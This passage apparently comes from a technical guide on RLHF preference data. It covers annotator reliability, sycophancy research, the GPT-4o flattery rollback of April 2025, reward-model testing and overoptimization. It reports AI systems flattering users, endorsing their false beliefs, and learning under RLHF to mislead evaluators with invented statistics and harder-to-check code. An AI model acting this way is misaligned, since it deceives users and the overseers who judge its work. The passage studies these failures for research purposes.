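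Double labelling, in which two people judge the same pair, can reveal shared confusion as well as individual mistakes. A third person can then adjudicate, deciding only the pairs on which the first two disagree. If all three are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the final labels are 94% accurate. A majority vote of three is equally accurate but needs three judgments per pair instead of about 2.3. If the third person is an expert who is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 96%, and the expert adjudicates only a quarter of the pairs. The expert should also check a sample of the pairs on which the first two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

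Annotators' standards can drift over months as they get tired, pick up habits from each other or see different kinds of answers. Mixing a fixed set of about 100 old pairs back into their work, a few at a time, can reveal this drift. If one person's accuracy on these pairs falls from 90% to 80%, that person probably needs help, but if everyone's falls, the instructions or how people understand them have more likely changed. Developers also need new gold questions taken from the current model's answers. OpenAI's 2019 project lacked such questions.

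### Annotators who secretly use language models

An annotator who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice may pass every check described so far, leaving the developer with AI labels from an unknown model instead of the human judgment it paid for. The chatbot will usually answer clear gold questions correctly and make the same choice when a comparison is repeated, and two annotators who use the same chatbot will agree with each other.

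The best recent evidence on how often crowd workers use language models to write their answers comes from surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025 to answer questions about drones, and recorded when they copied and pasted text. Their checks flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) who took the basic version of the survey on Prolific, and 41 of 49 (84%) on MTurk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. Nobody knows for certain which answers came from a language model, although many MTurk participants admitted using one.

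When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, though the drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% still used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

These rates may not apply to preference labelling. Survey participants had to write text, which makes a chatbot tempting but leaves evidence when they paste its answer. Preference annotators only click on A or B. Some may not bother with a chatbot for that, but those who do are harder to catch.

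For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. This figure doesn't measure what share of workers cheat. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, so a speed check would have missed many of them.

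Programs that detect AI-written text don't help when annotators only choose labels and write nothing. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing annotators with each other and with a language model's labels. For instance, a developer could take all the pairs for which a model chose A and check whether two annotators still agree more often than they would by chance. If so, they share some information that the model's label doesn't explain; otherwise, one of them may be copying the model or guessing. The method found low-effort annotators in real datasets, but it depends on the developer having labels similar to those the cheaters use.

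For now, developers can explicitly forbid annotators from using language models, record when they copy text, with their consent, and ask those they suspect to explain a few choices in a live conversation. They shouldn't dismiss annotators for agreeing with a model, because every good annotator will agree with it when one response is clearly better.

### What workers report

circe's account of the friend's time at Outlier describes several costs that the advertised rate leaves out. The friend did two hours of unpaid onboarding. If the model solved one of his problems quickly, Outlier counted the problem as too easy and paid nothing, so he could lose an hour's work. Automated replies answered his messages within a minute. One day Outlier closed his account and told him that it could not give "specific details regarding the nature of the violation".

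This is one person's experience, told by a friend, and the essay includes no reply from the company. Scale described its practices differently for the earlier HelpSteer3 paper, which concerned another project. It said that pay reflects skill and local living costs, support is available at all hours, specialists review pay disputes, and a hotline takes anonymous complaints. Translated said that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad ratings. It also limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for jobs. Neither statement includes pay figures or the results of complaints.

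Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, and who said that people cheated and then complained when the platform removed them. Both this account and the complaints may be true, because a platform that uses imperfect checks to catch real cheating will also remove some honest people.

None of these reports measures how the practices affect labels, though some effects are plausible. Paying half as much for reviews encourages people to rush the step meant to catch mistakes. Refusing to pay for easy problems encourages needlessly obscure ones. A strict time limit would discourage annotators from checking facts. Closing accounts without explanation loses experienced annotators, and those who remain don't learn what went wrong.

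Higher pay alone may not fix poor work. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour and required the same approval record on both platforms, yet their checks flagged ten times as many people on MTurk as on the other platform. The two platforms attract different people, so this doesn't show that pay has no effect. A developer could test whether paying for more time helps by randomly assigning some annotators extra paid time to check facts, then comparing their accuracy with that of the other annotators on gold questions that require fact-checking.

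## Answers that please or convince without being right

An annotator who follows the instructions, takes her time and passes every gold question can still choose a wrong answer because it looks right to her. Her label records which answer seemed better, and training rewards the policy for producing answers that seem better to annotators. The policy therefore tends to lose the faults that annotators notice and keep the ones they miss.

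Suppose a user writes, "I always leave cooked rice out overnight and I've never been ill, so it must be safe." One answer agrees and explains that cooking has already killed the bacteria. The other says that some spores survive cooking and can produce toxins while the rice sits out. A rater might prefer the first answer because it tells the user what she wants to hear, which is sycophancy, or because its explanation sounds scientific. A wrong answer can be just as convincing when the user hasn't expressed an opinion.

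### How much annotators reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

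Those assistants are obsolete, but the researchers also examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that developers still use. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict which answer the annotator chose. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also improved that chance.

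This analysis counts all agreement alike, even when the user is right. To separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade both how far each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. In validation tests, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The study applied this method to three collections: HH-RLHF; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between answers from two models; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

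The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. So people don't generally choose flattery, and much of the lead for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. But a reward model may not learn to tell those cases from flattery. If most users in a dataset make true claims, raters usually have good reason to prefer agreement, and "agree with the user" becomes a shortcut that predicts the labels well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing the mix of valid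 and invalid claims before training. A developer can also pay for more prompts in which the user is wrong.

### From a slight preference to a habit

A small tilt in the labels can produce a large change in the policy. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the policy that best balances score against the KL penalty follows this rule:

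new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(score gap / penalty strength)

A model that agreed with the user 20% of the time before training agrees 36% of the time after training with a penalty strength of 0.5, and 94% of the time with a strength of 0.1. A model that started at 1% rises to only 2% and 37% at the same two strengths, so a model that already answers correctly whatever the user believes is much safer.

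*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which scores can vary within each group. Sycophancy increases when agreeing answers carry more weight among the high-scoring answers that training favours. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

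Counting wins can mislead about which kind of answer scores higher. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the agreeing answer, 55–45, in nine of ten pairs, and strongly prefer the correction, 95–5, in the tenth. The average log-odds in favor of the agreeing answer are (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10, or about −0.11. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, corrections get the higher average score even though they lose in nine of the ten pairs. When nearly all annotators recognize and reject a dangerous falsehood, their judgments can offset many mild preferences for agreement.

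To test whether real reward models favor sycophantic answers, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment involved no annotators, so it doesn't show that biased labels caused the higher scores.

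Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed effects from Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic trained on both human and AI labels. Best-of-n selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it.

Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference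 training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points, came from training one model on verifiable rewards, which do not use preference labels.

This weakens the claim that annotators are the main source of sycophancy, but they may still contribute to it. Other models, which had probably been through preference training themselves, wrote much of the example data. The three projects also used DPO or a related method, so the results provide little evidence about PPO with a reward model. Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy from the models' internal activity, and in all three projects' preference data, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones.

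Developers should therefore check their example answers as well as their comparisons. Preference training still gives them a chance to remove sycophancy, wherever it came from. Sharma and colleagues point out that if the reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, training should have removed it from Claude 2, but Claude 2 was still sycophantic.

### Length and formatting

Annotators also reward qualities they can see before checking anything. OpenAI's 2020 project found that length is one of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network StackExchange learned to write longer, lower-quality answers. Headings, bold text and numbered lists can also make a weak answer look organized.

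Annotators' biases toward formatting and length are easier to test for than sycophancy because developers can change an answer's appearance without changing its content. They can show one group of annotators the plain text and another the formatted version, each paired with the same competing answer. If the formatted version wins more often, the difference in win rates measures the bias, except where the formatting helps the reader. Testing for length bias takes more care because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

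### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI learned from an update to GPT-4o that user approval can hide serious problems. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

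In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when adjusting the model's personality and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the problem worse.

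Before release, standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy.

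OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the trial. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly warned in 2019 against testing a model with the same annotators who trained it.

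Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's judgment. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models earlier, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It promised to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction. That may help when users come to regret bad advice, but users who never discover a mistake can stay satisfied.

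OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### User feedback compared with paid annotation

User feedback is cheap, plentiful and based on real problems. Users also know whether an answer met their needs, which annotators may have to guess. But users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when it is wrong. The developer also cannot easily give them guidelines or check their ratings with questions whose answers are known. Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. And because a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, the developer can't tell from it whether a franker answer would have been better.

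Chatbot Arena, which records users' votes, can be roughly compared with HH-RLHF, which records the choices of paid annotators playing the part of users. Averaged over all claims, the two groups favoured agreeable answers about equally, but they differed when the user's claim had serious consequences. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, the lead for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The largest lead in the earlier table, 23.4 points, was also for Chatbot Arena users with invalid claims about morals or relationships. People describing their own quarrels presumably have more reason to want support than people paid to invent them. The topics and models also differed between the two datasets, so this evidence is only suggestive.

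User feedback is therefore safer for finding problems than for rewarding answers. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Developers could send those conversations to trained annotators, along with a sample of thumbs-up answers to check for flattery. Developers would still learn from real use, but a user's approval alone would not raise an answer's reward.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

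Even a judge with no stake in the answer can be misled. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes answers more correct or just harder to fault, using two tasks for which they already knew the right results. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

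The researchers trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on judgments people made of similar arguments without a time limit. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they simulated the evaluators. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This simulated reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the human judgments themselves.

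The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
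|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, readers would have done better by tossing a coin. (The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

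The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the later version. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

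The models' wrong answers had improved in the ways that evaluators checked. Before RLHF, a model might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One argument supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was correct. The faulty programs became harder to read, so people relied more on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed in full.

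Both models were small and date from 2023, and nobody has shown that current models produce effects of the same size. The time limit was also severe, because most people would need about a quarter of an hour just to read the passage. However, giving labelers more time may not be enough, because the task-specific reward model was trained on untimed judgments, and the policy trained with it still misled evaluators who were short of time.

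### More time, better sources and different judges

More time and access to sources are the easiest remedies to buy. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could judge these questions well in the right conditions. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their evaluators' time limit, so we don't know how much each extra minute would help.

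Expertise helps only if it covers the kind of mistake being checked for. The programmers knew Python, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. Catching the errors required someone who could work out which unusual inputs would break the programs. Paying for experts also achieves little if their objections can't change the decision. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's experienced testers had doubts, but the company overruled them.

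Shapira and colleagues, like Lambert, worry about letting the writer of a prompt judge the answers. They suspect this makes reward models more sycophantic. They haven't tested the idea, but a developer could test it cheaply by having both the writer and a stranger judge the same pairs of answers. A stranger may miss what the writer needed, though, so the writer is often the better judge on questions of taste.

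People can be fooled by a wrong answer even when they did not write the prompt. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to each, one that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. To make the test demanding, the researchers used a reward model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The workers could not search the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

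Claude 2's reward model also usually favoured explained corrections, although for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. This suggests that including explained corrections among the answers annotators compare would be an inexpensive improvement. If the only honest option is a blunt "that's wrong", annotators may choose the sycophantic one because it is more informative, and the reward model will learn to favour sycophancy.

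In a further test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each prompt, and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth made the selection. Good answers were often available, so a better reward model might have selected more of them.

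### Helping people judge with AI

A second model can point out mistakes that annotators miss. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to criticize code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models found more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

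The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead an annotator to reject good code and reward a worse program. Reviewers working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, which is itself useful in a feedback system.

Annotators who are shown a model's suggestions can also adopt them instead of using their own judgment. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models then appeared more accurate when tested on these labels than on labels made without help. A developer who labelled data with a model's suggestions and then tested the same model on those labels would partly be measuring how well the model agrees with itself.

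Incentives don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's readings of emissions tables, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Paying the best performers a bonus did not improve accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides the most detailed evidence on how to design assistance. People recruited through Prolific checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and an AI fact-checker checked the same sentences by searching the web. The fact-checker was more accurate than the people over all 1,918 sentences. But on the 280 where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

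The researchers tried ten forms of assistance, which showed people different amounts of the fact-checker's work. Showing its explanation, verdict and confidence led people to trust it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people handled the 280 uncertain sentences and the fact-checker handled the rest, which implies that people were now right on about 85% of those 280.

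As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that revealed more of the fact-checker's opinion made them less accurate. Developers who keep annotators for months will have to repeat the comparison and may have to withdraw the help from the most experienced ones.

### Where better resourcing stops helping

A developer can now buy more time, searchable sources, independent judges and better examples. These work only if someone can recognize the right answer at an affordable cost. When nobody can, the developer needs a way to get reliable judgments from people who would answer less accurately than the model.

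One candidate is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides after hearing both. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test doesn't support that gain. Even at 57.6% accuracy, many labels would be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes experiments with four kinds of oversight, in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

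Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so developers must detect both false beliefs and subtle forms of agreement. If they miss flattery through selective emphasis, training may produce more of it.

Tools that look for signs of deception inside a model have not solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

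## Testing the reward model and collecting fresh labels

Developers can catch many of these faults before release by testing in stages, starting with the cheapest. They check whether the reward model predicts choices it has not seen, then whether it handles deliberately hard pairs. Then they train a policy on a small scale and ask new people to judge its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a high reward-model score is not enough.

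### Held-out comparisons

The first test uses comparisons that the developers kept out of training. They should hold back every comparison from a given prompt, because two comparisons from the same prompt often share an answer, which the reward model would already have been trained on.

Errors in the test labels limit how well this test can measure a reward model's accuracy. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and improving it to 90% raises its score only to 70%.

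Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, while training Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on the new data raised the reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when it was tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A developer who tested only on single labels might have concluded that the new data barely helped.

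Training only on the unanimous pairs gave no further improvement, so second and third opinions were more useful in the test set than in the training set. Nie and colleagues caution, however, that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in the training set too.

Pairs on which annotators all agree are also easier than average, so developers should separately check the reward model's calibration on pairs where annotators disagree. Among the pairs where the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, annotators should choose that answer about 70% of the time.

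### Deliberately hard pairs

A reward model can pass the first test by learning the annotators' bad habits, since the same people labelled both sets. Developers therefore need pairs on which those habits lead to the wrong choice. For the cooking assistant, they could pair a correct two-sentence answer about cooling rice with a long, friendly one whose advice would make someone ill. Among public tests, RM-Bench varies the style and length of answers, and reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases.

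Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a broader test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the one right answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The test covers six areas:

- factual accuracy, with subtle errors often placed deep in the answer
- precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u"
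- mathematics
- safety, meaning when to help and when to refuse
- focus, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question
- ties, where several answers are equally good

The ties test uses prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between two correct answers such as red and green.

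Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best in the published table, an 8-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on judging whether responses followed precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it picks answers in other tests. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's score and its average result was 0.87. A high correlation is easier to get with such a wide range of models, but the score is still a reasonable guide for best-of-n.

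The benchmark score was a much poorer guide for RLHF. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similar ones, averaging about 60.3, the score a DPO version had reached. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from their runs, which may hide some differences, because a reward model that briefly improved the policy and then made it worse would still look good.

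Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. They came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different branch of the model family from Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Results also fell sharply when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A likely reason is that a reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those mistakes. Best-of-16 does less damage because it chooses only among answers the starting model already writes. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

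Checking a second public benchmark adds little information, because scores on four other tests correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores across the 17 reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse RLHF results.

### A small training run

Developers therefore have to train something to find out how a policy will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. (This is a different Gao from the author of the 2024 label-flipping study.)

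"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, because the experiments needed far more judgments than the researchers could buy from people. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy. As they optimized harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

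Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain is 0.6 when the reward model chooses from about 6 answers, peaks at 0.8 with about 150, and falls back to 0.6 with about 22,000. In reinforcement learning, quality rises and falls more slowly with KL distance.

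The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Making four passes over the same labels did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as many labels improved it substantially.

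A larger policy started out better and so gained less from training, but it reached its peak at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, but if the pattern holds generally, a developer can use a small policy to estimate when to stop training a large one. They also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not produce a better policy at any given KL distance, although they warned that this result may depend on their settings.

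The gold model made no mistakes by definition, so these curves don't show the effect of annotators' mistakes. If annotators reward flattery, both the proxy and the "gold" score could rise while the answers get worse for users. The reward model's own score can also fail to reveal label errors, as Wu's experiment showed.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and adds that it can begin before training finishes one pass through the data.

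Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data quantity. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score a proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises that score slightly more than going from 30,000 to 300,000, at a tenth of the cost.

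Their theory also implies that the KL distance worth training to grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify at most about 2.3 more units. A developer who buys more labels but leaves the KL penalty unchanged may miss part of the benefit.

The evidence strongly supports slow growth but doesn't establish this exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in the main experiment (explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%). The pattern persisted when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues took 300 pairs from every prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts, whereas human projects usually spread their labels across many more. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

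The cheapest way for developers to run this test on their own project requires no training. Trusted judges compare the answers that the reward model picks from 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. If the judges see no improvement after 16 but the reward model's scores keep rising, the reward model needs work. Otherwise, the developer does a short reinforcement-learning run, saves the policy at several points, and has the judges compare each saved version with the starting model.

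### A fresh human evaluation

People who did not supply the training labels should do the final evaluation, because the policy was trained to match the labelers' preferences. The new judges may still share some of the labelers' biases, such as a preference for long answers, so someone also has to check the facts in a sample of the policy's answers.

Nie and colleagues had people chat with two versions of a model at once. At each turn, people chose between an answer from each version, but the system picked at random which answer would continue the conversation, so that the history favoured neither version. Before the public launch, people preferred new versions to their predecessors in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward models had overestimated these win rates, predicting 53.6% to 57.6%.

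Small gains like these take many comparisons to confirm. A developer needs about 3,100 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from 50%, but only about 800 if the true rate is 55%.

Meta also ran week-long trials in which randomly chosen users received the new model. These trials measure how people actually use a model, but users may return to a model because it flatters them. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update failed to detect that the model flattered users.

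### Why labels go stale

A policy that passes all four tests usually no longer gives answers like the ones annotators judged. Early comparisons for the cooking assistant might pair safe advice about rice with unsafe advice. Once the policy always gives safe advice, its answers may differ in new ways, such as whether they cite an invented food-safety rule. If annotators never compared answers with and without invented rules, the reward model has no basis for penalizing answers that contain them.

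The usual response is to collect labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could gain. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

β × d × ln k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers did not test it. It also predicts that extra rounds would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise in the scores.

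Meta's work on Llama 2 is the best-known historical example. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices, notes that Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets such as HH-RLHF while it waited for its own labels. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta then collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models writing the answers improved, annotators found it harder to choose between them and rated far more pairs as nearly equal.

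Each later label therefore carries less information. If careful people would split 80–20 between two answers, a majority vote of five people identifies the preferred one 94% of the time. With a 55–45 split, the same reliability takes roughly 250 people.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more recent case in which Meta took a model through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The table shows how accurately reward models predicted annotators' choices in four batches, collected about a month apart.

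| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
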